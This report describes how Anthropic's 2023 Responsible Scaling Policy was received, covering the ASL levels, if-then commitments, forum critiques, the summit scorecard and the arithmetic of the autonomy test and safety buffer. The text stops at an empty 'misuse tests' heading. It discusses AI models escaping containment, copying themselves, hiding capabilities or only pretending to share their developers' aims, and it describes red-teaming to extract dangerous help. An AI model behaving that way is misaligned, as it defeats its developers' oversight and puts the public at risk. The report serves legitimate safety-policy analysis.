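# How Anthropic's First Responsible Scaling Policy Was Received in 2023

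## What Anthropic published on 19 September 2023 and who responded

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, will have in place as its models grow more capable. It also sets out when the company will stop training a model, or keep it from users, because those measures are not ready. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called it the original "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, in *Responsible Scaling*. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so later. Anthropic has revised its policy several times, most heavily in version 3.0, which Williams and Freund described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in 2026. The first version drew eleven weeks of close reading, nearly all of it from people who already worked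 on the risks of AI or worried about them.

### Why tie training to tests

Developers improve their models mainly by scaling them, which in Anthropic's usage means using more computing power in training or finding better algorithms. They cannot know beforehand exactly what a larger model will be able to do. A company may think that a future model could help someone kill thousands of people, but that its present models could not. Stopping now would mean giving up a great deal to prevent harms that its current models cannot cause, while continuing without checking could mean discovering the danger too late. Under an RSP, the company continues, tests its models for dangerous abilities as it goes, and stops if it finds such an ability before the protections against it are ready.

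The usual definition of an RSP comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by ARC Evals, the evaluation group that developed the idea and renamed itself METR that December. An RSP states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

The group illustrated this with biological weapons. Someone with enough training could probably build one today, and a language model that walked novices through the laboratory protocols would give many more people that expertise. A developer about to build such a model would need security good enough to keep thieves from copying it. Before letting anyone use the model, including its own staff, the developer would also need to be confident that users could not get the model to help them build a weapon. If the developer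 lacked reliable safeguards on use, it could not let anyone use the model. If it lacked the necessary security, it would have to secure the model as well as it could and stop building similar ones until its security improved.

### The structure of the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) makes the same distinction between containment risks and deployment risks. Containment risks come from merely possessing a powerful model. A thief might copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), or the model might escape during internal use. Deployment risks come from people using the model, whether customers or malicious insiders. Containment measures govern when Anthropic may train a model or continue training it, and deployment measures govern when anyone may use it. A company could therefore be allowed to hold a model before it is allowed to sell it.

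Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the event directly, and the event had to be one that would not have happened without it. Anthropic left other harms to other work, including misinformation, bias, and slower social harms in which AI plays an indirect part.

Anthropic saw at least two ways such a catastrophe could happen. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, for example with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or a cyberattack. The other is that a model able to act on its own, copy itself and gather resources might spread and behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users wanted, because the methods for steering such systems are imperfect.

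For the overall scheme Anthropic borrowed from biology. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work under biosafety levels, and each level up demands stricter precautions. Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* (2023), a forum review, spelled out the parallel. Level 1 covers organisms that pose no threat of infection to healthy adults, level 2 moderate hazards such as HIV, and level 3 potentially lethal diseases that people catch by breathing, such as SARS. Level 4 adds the absence of any vaccine or treatment. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) climb in the same way:

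| Level | Dangerous capability | Containment measures (to train or store the model) | Deployment measures (to let anyone use it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe: a language model from 2018, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | Early signs only, such as bioweapon information too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 during training | Published model descriptions, rules of acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse, channels for reporting faults |
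| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level ability to act autonomously | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense; need-to-know access to training methods; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive attempts by outside-calibre experts to extract dangerous help, for every form of access; automated detection of misuse; controls on internal use; deadlines for fixing known ways round the safeguards |
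| ASL-4 | Undefined; Anthropic promised a definition before it first trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strictly, "ASL-3" names a set of precautions, as "biosafety level 3" does. But Anthropic also used the term loosely for a model dangerous enough to need those precautions, and the commentators mostly used it that way too.

Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in its comparison with biology. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that people have studied, but the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic would therefore have to start following parts of the policy before it could write the rest, which it likened to building an aeroplane while flying it.

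Anthropic measured "increase in risk" against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks, and left other companies' language models out of the baseline. If it had included them, one reckless release by a competitor would have made every later model look harmless by comparison. A model's level can still fall, for instance if defences against biological attack improve.

Anthropic supplemented the levels with rules for its own conduct. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that was eventually to elect a majority of the board. A Responsible Scaling Officer was to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on progress and shortcomings. Anthropic also committed to plan its finances so it could afford a pause in training, to publish test results after release where possible,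 and to hold companies that distribute its models to the same or similar safety measures.

The policy changed nothing for customers in September 2023, as Anthropic (2023) said in the accompanying announcement. Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The demanding requirements would start at ASL-3, which Anthropic thought might become relevant within a year or two.

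### Where the idea came from

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the RSP framework, and ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of the framework's intellectual content and design. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researched how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. ARC Evals was its testing arm and was by then preparing to become a separate organisation. It had already worked with Anthropic on testing a Claude model's ability to act autonomously, and it advised on the tests in the new policy.

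On 21 July 2023, about two months before the policy, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Anthropic and other leading developers. Several companies agreed to test whether their systems could replicate themselves, and Anthropic promised to protect its model weights as core intellectual property. Anthropic said the policy's ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with its July commitments, so for the models of the time the policy mostly restated existing practice.

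In the policy, Anthropic committed not only to test its models but also to act on bad results. Anthropic drew this distinction itself when describing red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to make a model do harm. At ASL-3, it committed to withhold the model if the experts found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, rather than just to carry out the exercise.

### Eleven weeks of responses

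The detailed debate took place mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field argues in public. This report orders most of the events below by the timestamps in *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

- On 19 September Anthropic published the policy, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an employee, posted the announcement on LessWrong. Replies in the thread ran from cheers to a wish that the document did not exist.
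- On 26 September ARC Evals published its explainer on RSPs in general.
- On 14 October Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, urged people who were campaigning for a pause in AI development to back such policies. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft this one, as the post discloses in its first lines.
- On 24 October Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, called Anthropic's version a significant step in the right direction and listed its faults. Besides having designed much of the framework, Christiano was one of the five initial trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
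- On 25 October Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, published the most hostile of the long reviews. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, measured RSPs against the standards of other dangerous industries, after some ten months of work on AI in European and international standards bodies.
- On 27 October Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, defended RSPs as a compromise while saying that he would prefer a worldwide pause. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been working to get such policies adopted. He declared that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.
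- On 28 October the pseudonymous Vaniver followed with a short, mixed review, and disclosed a housemate and several friends at Anthropic as well as a holding in OpenAI.
- On 29 October Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, published a written dialogue. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the more suspicious of the two. Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with most of what Christiano had written.
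- On 1 and 2 November the British government held its AI Safety Summit, for which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had prepared remarks on the policy.
- On 5 December Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, went through Anthropic's text clause by clause. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and had meant the piece to appear straight after the summit.

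The cluster in late October was partly due to the summit. Britain's technology department issued guidance that month on "responsible capability scaling", and companies published their own practices for the summit. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), welcomed the government's support and asked all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Anthropic's policy was becoming a template for other companies, so its critics had more at stake.

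The criticism had at least one visible effect, when ARC Evals edited its page on RSPs on 26 October. ARC Evals had at first called RSPs one of the most promising paths to reducing the risk of major catastrophes. *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a copy on LessWrong from 28 September, preserves that wording. In the new text, ARC Evals claimed that RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual, and added that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

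### How far the debate represents wider opinion

The three best-known defenders, Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky, all had ties to Anthropic, the RSP idea, or both. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wondered how much Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. Habryka had a broader worry. He thought most people in AI safety already worked for AI companies, and he expected that outsiders would soon have little influence by withholding approval.

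The reviewers' ties do not neatly predict their opinions, though. Christiano and Karnofsky both wrote that a durable global pause would reduce the danger further, which was hardly Anthropic's position. Vaniver and Mowshowitz, who were not involved in the policy, each praised parts of it. The ties are a reason to check the defenders' arguments carefully, and those arguments are specific enough to check.

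A more serious limit is that few people took part in the debate. Press coverage of the policy appears to have been slight, and the close analysis came from forums and newsletters. According to LessWrong's index, the ten threads for the announcement, the explainer, the reviews and Amodei's remarks drew a little over 200 comments in total, about a third of them under Hubinger's post. Some of the posts also ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers. A few politicians had used the phrase "responsible scaling". METR's explainer cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. The detailed responses that survive come from a few dozen well-informed people, many of whom knew one another, so they are poor evidence of what legislators, rival companies or the public thought of the policy.

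## The if-then commitment and the praise for it

Most of the praise for Anthropic's policy was for the kind of promise it made, known as an if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them.

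### Trigger, safeguard and default

Karnofsky's worked example, which is close to the one ARC Evals used, is a model that could coach someone through building a catastrophic weapon. That ability is the trigger. The safeguard is protection against both misuse by users and theft of the weights. The default is that a developer who cannot provide this protection does not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to halt development earlier, when warning signs appear.

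A company without a default can miss a safety target, carry on, and merely have missed a target. A company that has promised to stop in that case breaks its word by carrying on. Companies often make weaker promises that sound similar:

| Kind of promise | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | "We build and test our AI for safety" | Almost nothing that an outsider could prove |
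| Promise to run a test | "Experts will attack the model before we release it" | Releasing the model without the exercise |
| If-then commitment | "If the model has dangerous knowledge, we will not release it unless experts attack it and fail to get dangerous help" | Releasing the model after the experts succeeded |

Anthropic's red-teaming promise for ASL-3 is an if-then commitment. Under it, world-class experts working with prompt engineers must attack the system and fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this to take specialists in the relevant threat at least many dozens of hours per subject. It said it might also run controlled experiments comparing the success of two groups about as skilled as real attackers, one with the model and one without.

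The experts' attempts had to fail against every form in which Anthropic offered the model. If Anthropic wanted to let customers retrain the model or to publish its weights, the experts could use the same access. Anthropic conceded that such a release might never pass the test.

The trigger and the safeguard need different tests. When deciding whether a model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would disregard its training to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could probably remove that training for less than 1% of the original training cost. It would keep the refusals and misuse detection working when testing whether a model was safe to release.

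Anthropic's default procedure begins when a model triggers a test. If the containment measures for the next level are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they are not ready, it pauses training and studies whether the test was too cautious. If the model turns out to be well short of the danger, Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes training. If the model is close to it, training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and its leaders decide whether to delete them.

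Mowshowitz was very happy with the lockdown, and wanted deletion to be automatic from ASL-4 upwards. He objected to the rule for a model already on sale that turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Under that rule, Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check for emergencies among existing customers. Mowshowitz would have shut the model down before holding the meeting.

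Karnofsky thought the format had a political advantage. People who expect dangerous AI soon can support an if-then commitment because they expect it to produce safeguards soon. People who think the danger is remote can support it because they expect to pay for some testing and little else. Test designers can also use the commitment to work out what to look for, and a company's security staff can use it to see what they must have ready and roughly when. Anthropic later reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

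### What the reviewers praised

Christiano named four merits in Anthropic's policy:

- Anthropic specified test results that would move it to ASL-3.
- It stated what its security at ASL-3 should achieve, and described measures for getting there.
- It required itself to publish a definition of ASL-4 and a way of testing for it, with the board's approval, before scaling past ASL-3.
- It gave preliminary guidance on what would trigger ASL-4 and what protections that level would need.

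Christiano valued the test results because reaching a concrete threshold led to a concrete action. He thought there was a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. His praise fits the autonomy half of the ASL-3 definition better than the biological weapons half. For autonomy, Anthropic set a pass mark of success on half of a listed set of tasks. It had no comparable figure for biological weapons and was still developing those tests with outside experts. Christiano called the existing tests extremely rough and preliminary.

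Anthropic's security goal was to keep out hackers, terrorist groups and industrial spies. The goal excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and Anthropic admitted that a state could steal the model weights at significant expense. Mowshowitz thought a state might well find the expense worthwhile, but he still preferred a company that admitted the risk to one that hid it.

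The other two merits Christiano listed concern ASL-4, a level that Anthropic had not yet defined. The preliminary guidance for it included security against motivated states, which Christiano expected to be extremely difficult, and a positive case that the model was safe, which he thought would require new science. But Anthropic offered the guidance as an early guess that would probably change, so this part of the policy committed the company to very little. The improvements Christiano hoped for cover much the same ground as the merits he listed: better tests, a plan for auditing security, independent oversight of changes to the policy, and more clarity about ASL-4.

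Vaniver applauded two of Anthropic's organisational promises and took both as signs of real commitment. The first was to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that needs its next model to pay its bills cannot easily stop. During a pause, Anthropic would keep its existing models available to partners. The second promise was to appoint the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the quarterly reports. Mowshowitz also thought the financial promise important and saw signs that Anthropic was already acting on it.

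Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with many burdensome commitments that no competitor had matched, especially on security. One of his examples was the rule about disregarding refusal training. Without that rule, Anthropic could have pointed to Claude's refusals as evidence that a model belonged at ASL-2. Anthropic instead judged models on what they knew, which made the stricter level harder to avoid.

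Christiano argued that a published policy lets the public and policymakers judge whether a developer's plans are adequate, and gives them a specific text to press the developer about. Staff can use the text too, and Anthropic was to have a procedure for reporting breaches, including anonymously, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic published in 2024, credited the written policy with clarifying the company's priorities.

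That benefit depends on people being able to rely on the text. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, acknowledged in the same post that the new version moved away from "hard commitments", but added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Habryka, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), said that year that the old policy had been unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

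The format spread. In a later review posted under Anthropic's announcement, Greenblatt thought the policy had probably been a substantial catalyst for similar ones, though he also found Anthropic's presentation of it misleading. By September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, sixteen companies had announced plans to write a similar policy. Not every framework published by then had all three parts. Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each capability required.

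### Hubinger's argument that RSPs are pauses done right

Hubinger made the most ambitious claim for the format. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by October campaigners were pressing for longer halts. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that these campaigners would get closer to what they wanted by supporting RSPs. His reasoning runs as follows:

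1. A pause, unlike a permanent stop, ends at some point. Anyone who wants one must therefore have some condition for ending it in mind.
2. Advocates can put that condition into an RSP, as something a developer must show before it resumes scaling.
3. Companies and governments can adopt a written condition. They do not know how to respond to a general call to pause, because it does not ask for any particular policy.
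4. They will also accept it more readily, because the strictest terms apply only to future models. Giving up possible future value is easier than giving up present value.
5. People who want a pause should therefore campaign for demanding conditions in RSPs, at companies and in government.

Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop, but did not think it was realistic yet. He thought that even they would do best to push for RSPs with thresholds that were practically impossible to meet. He also expected early successes to make later ones easier, and noted research suggesting that American presidents gain influence by winning votes in Congress rather than using it up. A modest first policy with openly acknowledged gaps could be such a win.

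The resumption condition he had in mind depends on the difference between two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something, such as copy itself to another computer, if it were trying to. Hubinger thought that developers could already run these reliably, with careful engineering and extra training to draw out what a model can do. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would in fact try, and nobody knew how to run those reliably.

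His plan therefore used capabilities evaluations while models were too weak to take control from humans. For stronger models, he wanted each RSP to contain an explicit blank, which researchers would fill once they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out, for example, that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. If researchers never reached that point, developers would remain paused.

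Several commenters rejected the third premise. One thought "stop building the most advanced models" was not much vaguer than an RSP. Another was willing to defend the six-month pause in the open letter. Hubinger asked when the pause would end if six months proved too short. The commenter conceded that the conditions for ending it might well resemble an RSP, but wanted a moratorium until there were RSPs that countries around the world could accept.

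Hubinger's critics mostly granted his first two premises, which concern how a pause ends. Their main disagreement with him was over what developers should do while the conditions are still being written. Under an RSP, developers keep scaling until a test result requires them to stop, whereas a moratorium would keep them stopped until somebody has written adequate conditions. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted an indefinite halt, proposed that developers promise not to scale unless they really needed to, and list the signs that would show they did. This is also an if-then commitment, but its trigger permits scaling rather than stopping it.

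Vaniver questioned how much anyone gained by waiting to pause. If a pause is meant to give safety research time, stopping with a model just short of ASL-3 might not be much better than stopping with the ASL-2 models of 2023. Hubinger's best answer is his fourth premise, which explains why companies might agree to the later stop but refuse the earlier one. However, that premise is about what is achievable and doesn't show that the later stop is safer.

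A reviewer revisited Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 and accepted something like the claim in its title for RSPs that governments enforce, but rejected it for voluntary ones. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

His argument was also about RSPs in general, and in the comments he mostly declined to discuss Anthropic's. But his post gives three criteria that can be used to judge Anthropic's policy. The first was capabilities tests that use extra training to draw out a model's abilities, which Anthropic promised. The second was that a policy explicitly leave blank the safety tests for the most dangerous models, which Anthropic roughly did by leaving ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic fell short on the third, which was evidence that the company would run its tests properly, such as a commitment to use an external auditor. In March 2024, IAPS was still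 urging Anthropic to have outsiders verify all its test results at ASL-3 instead of waiting for ASL-4.

### Akash's objection: a concrete form with little in it

A commenter posting as Akash called Hubinger's post the clearest account of RSPs so far, but objected that existing RSPs lacked the qualities it praised. A policy can include a trigger, a safeguard and a default without defining any of them clearly. Akash described what a good RSP would contain, and gave an invented example in which a developer whose model scored above 20 on a named test for deception would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a second, more conservative test. The table compares Akash's demands with Akash's judgement of existing RSPs and with Anthropic's text.

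| What a good RSP would contain | Akash's judgement in October 2023 | What Anthropic had written |
|---|---|---|
| Specific tests for specific dangerous capabilities | Largely unspecified | A task list and pass mark for autonomy; tests for biological weapons still in development |
| A clear consequence when a test triggers | Unclear; outsiders have to trust the company | A pause until containment measures are ready, unless Anthropic finds that the test was too cautious |
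| Named safeguards, with reasons to think they will work | Promises of better security and good safety techniques | A security goal, a list of measures and a red-teaming standard for ASL-3; only guesses for ASL-4 |
| Evidence that the tests will exist, work and err towards caution | No strong evidence; the science is very young | An admission that the field is young; tests designed to trigger early |
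| A way of dealing with reckless competitors | None without government | An exception for extreme emergencies |

Akash was somewhat harsh on the second and third points, where Anthropic had written more than "trust us". Anthropic's own admissions support the criticism on the fourth point.

Another commenter, Zach, replied that ARC Evals and Anthropic had not been reckless, and that writing the RSP Akash described was an unsolved problem because nobody knew which tests would work or how to handle a race between companies. Zach agreed that Anthropic's specific commitments were insufficient, but doubted that anyone could write much better ones and asked for suggestions.

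Akash accepted that writing a good RSP was hard, but argued that if nobody could write a good enough one, Anthropic and ARC Evals should have told governments so and asked for time and stronger powers, instead of presenting RSPs as a promising solution. Akash also thought that one or two weeks' work with a few advisers would probably produce better commitments, though Anthropic might find them too burdensome to adopt.

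Zach and Akash agreed on the state of the science. Zach compared Anthropic's policy with the best that anyone could have written, and it did well by that standard, while Akash compared it with what would make further scaling safe. A company can meet the first standard and fail the second, and in that case a well-written policy doesn't justify letting it continue scaling.

Another commenter in the thread had the opposite worry, that demanding concrete criteria too early could pressure researchers into measuring what is easy to measure and neglecting what matters. Hubinger answered that he was asking for concrete tests only of capabilities, which developers could already run, unlike tests of safety. His answer would satisfy this commenter more than it would satisfy Akash, whose invented example was a test for deception.

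### How Anthropic scored at the summit

Before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was responsible capability scaling. It published the request and the answers on 27 October as *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which gave reviewers a chance to compare companies. The government also released a list of 42 recommended practices that day.

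Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the companies against that list within days. Their group of fifteen included academics, specialists in AI regulation and technical researchers. They gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum score of 84. At least two people independently assigned or checked each mark.

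| Company | Score | Grade | Position on responsible capability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Had published its policy |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Was preparing one |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had announced a policy but not published it |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Had not published one |
| Meta | 48% | F | Had not published one |

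Anthropic led partly because it was the only company with a published scaling policy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI each lost more points in that area than in any other. Anthropic lost points mainly on training data, where it seems to have read a question about all its training data as a question about data from its users.

The scores measure how closely each company's statements matched the government's list, which is not the same as measuring safety. The marking was also generous to vague answers. A company that earned "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, ahead of Meta. Every practice had equal weight, so preparing to pause earned no more than doing some safety research. All six companies passed the safety research item, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected the government had worded too loosely. A small change in marking could also reorder the middle of the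 ranking, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only about one point apart out of 84.

Mowshowitz complained that the scores graded each answer on a curve, and that reality does not grade on a curve. He agreed that Anthropic came first, but thought the scores underrated OpenAI, which he placed clearly second. Soares gave every company an F, though he thought some of the Fs were much higher than others. But he counted it as progress that companies had begun to state conditions under which they would pause.

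In March 2024, IAPS followed its comparison with a narrower, more searching review that covered only Anthropic's policy and the practices IAPS considered essential to any RSP. It recommended that other companies copy Anthropic's commitment to pause. It also recommended that they add safeguards until the risk fell below a stated threshold, as Anthropic's policy required, rather than adopt a weaker policy of completing a fixed set of steps and carrying on. It mainly criticized where Anthropic had set the thresholds and how outsiders could check whether a model had reached them.

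## The dangerous-capability tests and the safety buffer

Besides the pass mark for autonomy, Anthropic set a schedule for all its tests, with a margin for error. These are the parts of the policy that an outsider could check with arithmetic.

### The autonomy test

Anthropic planned to test indirectly whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. It chose simpler tasks that a model would have to master first, so that the test would trigger before the model became dangerous. It listed five of these as placeholders, which it would use if it had to test a model right away. Three were exercises in hacking or stealing credentials, one was tampering with an open language model, and the last was ordinary web programming. A competent specialist would need roughly two to eight hours for each.

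The test works like this:

1. Anthropic trains the model to use a computer well, gives it practice on similar tasks, and makes sure it does not refuse harmful ones.
2. The model gets a computer with an internet connection and a written instruction. Nobody clarifies the instruction, even where it leaves out details that the model has to work out.
3. The model has ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computing per try. Anthropic chose that figure to match the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.
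4. If one try succeeds, the model passes the task.
5. If the model passes at least half the tasks, which here means three of the five, the test triggers.

Someone also reads the records of the failed attempts, in case the model had the ability but failed for some trivial reason, such as repeating the same step in a loop.

Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it thought that developers could easily improve such a model until it succeeded much more often. This makes the test far more sensitive than the phrase "half the tasks" suggests. Suppose that all five tasks are equally hard for the model and that its tries are independent. If it has a 10% chance on each try, it fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and so passes the task about 65% of the time. Its chances of passing exactly three, four and five tasks are then about 34%, 31% and 12%, which add up to a 77%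 chance of triggering the test. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Chance of success on one try | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of triggering the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that succeeds on just under 7% of tries has an even chance of setting off the alarm.

Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, picked out the 10% pass mark and the $1,000 budget as strong details. Christiano was confident that the threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, which is consistent with that design.

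The real chance of triggering could be a little lower than the table shows, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gains almost nothing from ten tries. Anthropic's wording could also confuse readers. The main text of the policy sets the trigger at a 50% "aggregate success rate", which a reader could take to mean half of all tries, and only the appendix explains the one-in-ten rule. If the trigger did mean half of all tries, a model with a 10% success rate would be far below it.

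### How the buffer works

To decide how often to test, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A company that doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much has raised its effective compute fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen before.

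Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after training ends. The tests were meant to trigger early, leaving a gap of about sixfold in effective compute before the point of real concern.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. If the test triggers at an effective compute of 100, the point of concern is at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 and sees nothing. The next test must come by 396, and it triggers. The model is still below 600 by a factor of about 1.5, and Anthropic could keep training within that margin while its staff finished the tests. With only a threefold buffer, the point of concern would be at 300, and the model could pass it unnoticed between two tests.

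A factor of 1.5 is a fairly thin margin. If, after the second test, someone found a prompting technique worth a doubling of effective compute, the model would be past the point of concern without further training. The three-monthly tests were supposed to catch such improvements, but not until the next one was due.

### Does capability rise smoothly?

The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities grow steadily with effective compute. If a model can suddenly gain a dangerous ability when its effective compute is between 99 and 396, the buffer gives no protection.

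Mowshowitz was happy that Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase, but he thought its assumptions about smooth scaling were far too strong, even for models that were not hiding their capabilities. He also doubted that outsiders' improvements on Anthropic's techniques would be limited. He argued that if a model jumped past the safety buffer, Anthropic should conclude that it had misunderstood scaling, and that testing at every twofold increase with a tenfold buffer would not correct that mistake.

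Dario Amodei conceded part of this in his remarks for the November summit. He said that the general trend of improvement was predictable, but that it was very difficult to predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. The buffer is set in effective compute, which measures the general trend, but it has to work for specific skills.

Anthropic never showed that its tests established the sixfold buffer. In its review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to do so, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer. It had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal for the time being because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly. Two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities "might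 change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

### Vaniver and Stein-Perlman on crossing the line

Vaniver had a different worry. However wide the buffer, at some point a company goes from having ASL-2 models to having an ASL-3 model. Vaniver thought this would be safer in a laboratory that already had ASL-3 protections than in one still run at ASL-2.

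Zach Stein-Perlman mostly disagreed in a reply to the post, arguing that a company looking specifically for early signs of a dangerous ability should notice them before the ability appears, and that the buffer exists to make sure of that. Stein-Perlman was more worried about the next stage, when a company has a dangerous model and needs some reason to believe it is still safe.

Vaniver asked what probability the word "should" implied. For example, if Anthropic's researchers thought there was a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase would produce an ASL-3 model, would that be low enough to go ahead, and what would Anthropic give up by putting the protections in place early? Stein-Perlman answered that more sensitive tests could raise the chance of detection about as high as a developer liked, though never to 100%. He saw this as an engineering problem, not a flaw in the basic idea.

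For abilities that the tests cover, Stein-Perlman has a good case. In the autonomy test, a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing it in ten tries and about a 96% chance in thirty. Allowing more tries would also produce more false alarms.

But neither this nor the policy settled Vaniver's example. Anthropic promised to forecast before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level, but it described the forecasts as information for its leaders and not as hard commitments, so it could expect a one-in-ten chance of an ASL-3 model and still start training under ASL-2 security. Anthropic later moved somewhat closer to Vaniver's position. Under the 2024 version of the policy, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If a model was only just below, the Responsible Scaling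 Officer could choose to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

### Dangers that nobody tests for

More sensitive tests do not help with a danger the testers have not thought of. Joe Collman, commenting on Hubinger's post, pointed out that an RSP takes effect only when a developer both detects an ability and realises that it matters. Collman also found nothing in Anthropic's policy about a model that skipped a level or reached the next one without detectable signs.

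His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. If no tester had thought of trying that, the tests would have missed whatever abilities it brought out. Collman argued that red-teaming can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Another commenter feared that companies would still define a safe model as one in which their tests had found no dangerous abilities.

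Hubinger repeated his view that capabilities tests were mostly a solved problem in theory and only needed to be run well. Collman called this an overstatement because, for misuse, the testers' methods would have to be as good as anything people invented later, and nobody can check that in advance.

In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including chain-of-thought prompting, which the testers already knew about. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps. The omission suggests that "just" running the tests well was harder than Hubinger made it sound, but it does not refute his claim about theory, because the failure was in how the tests were run.

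In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive.

### The misuse tests

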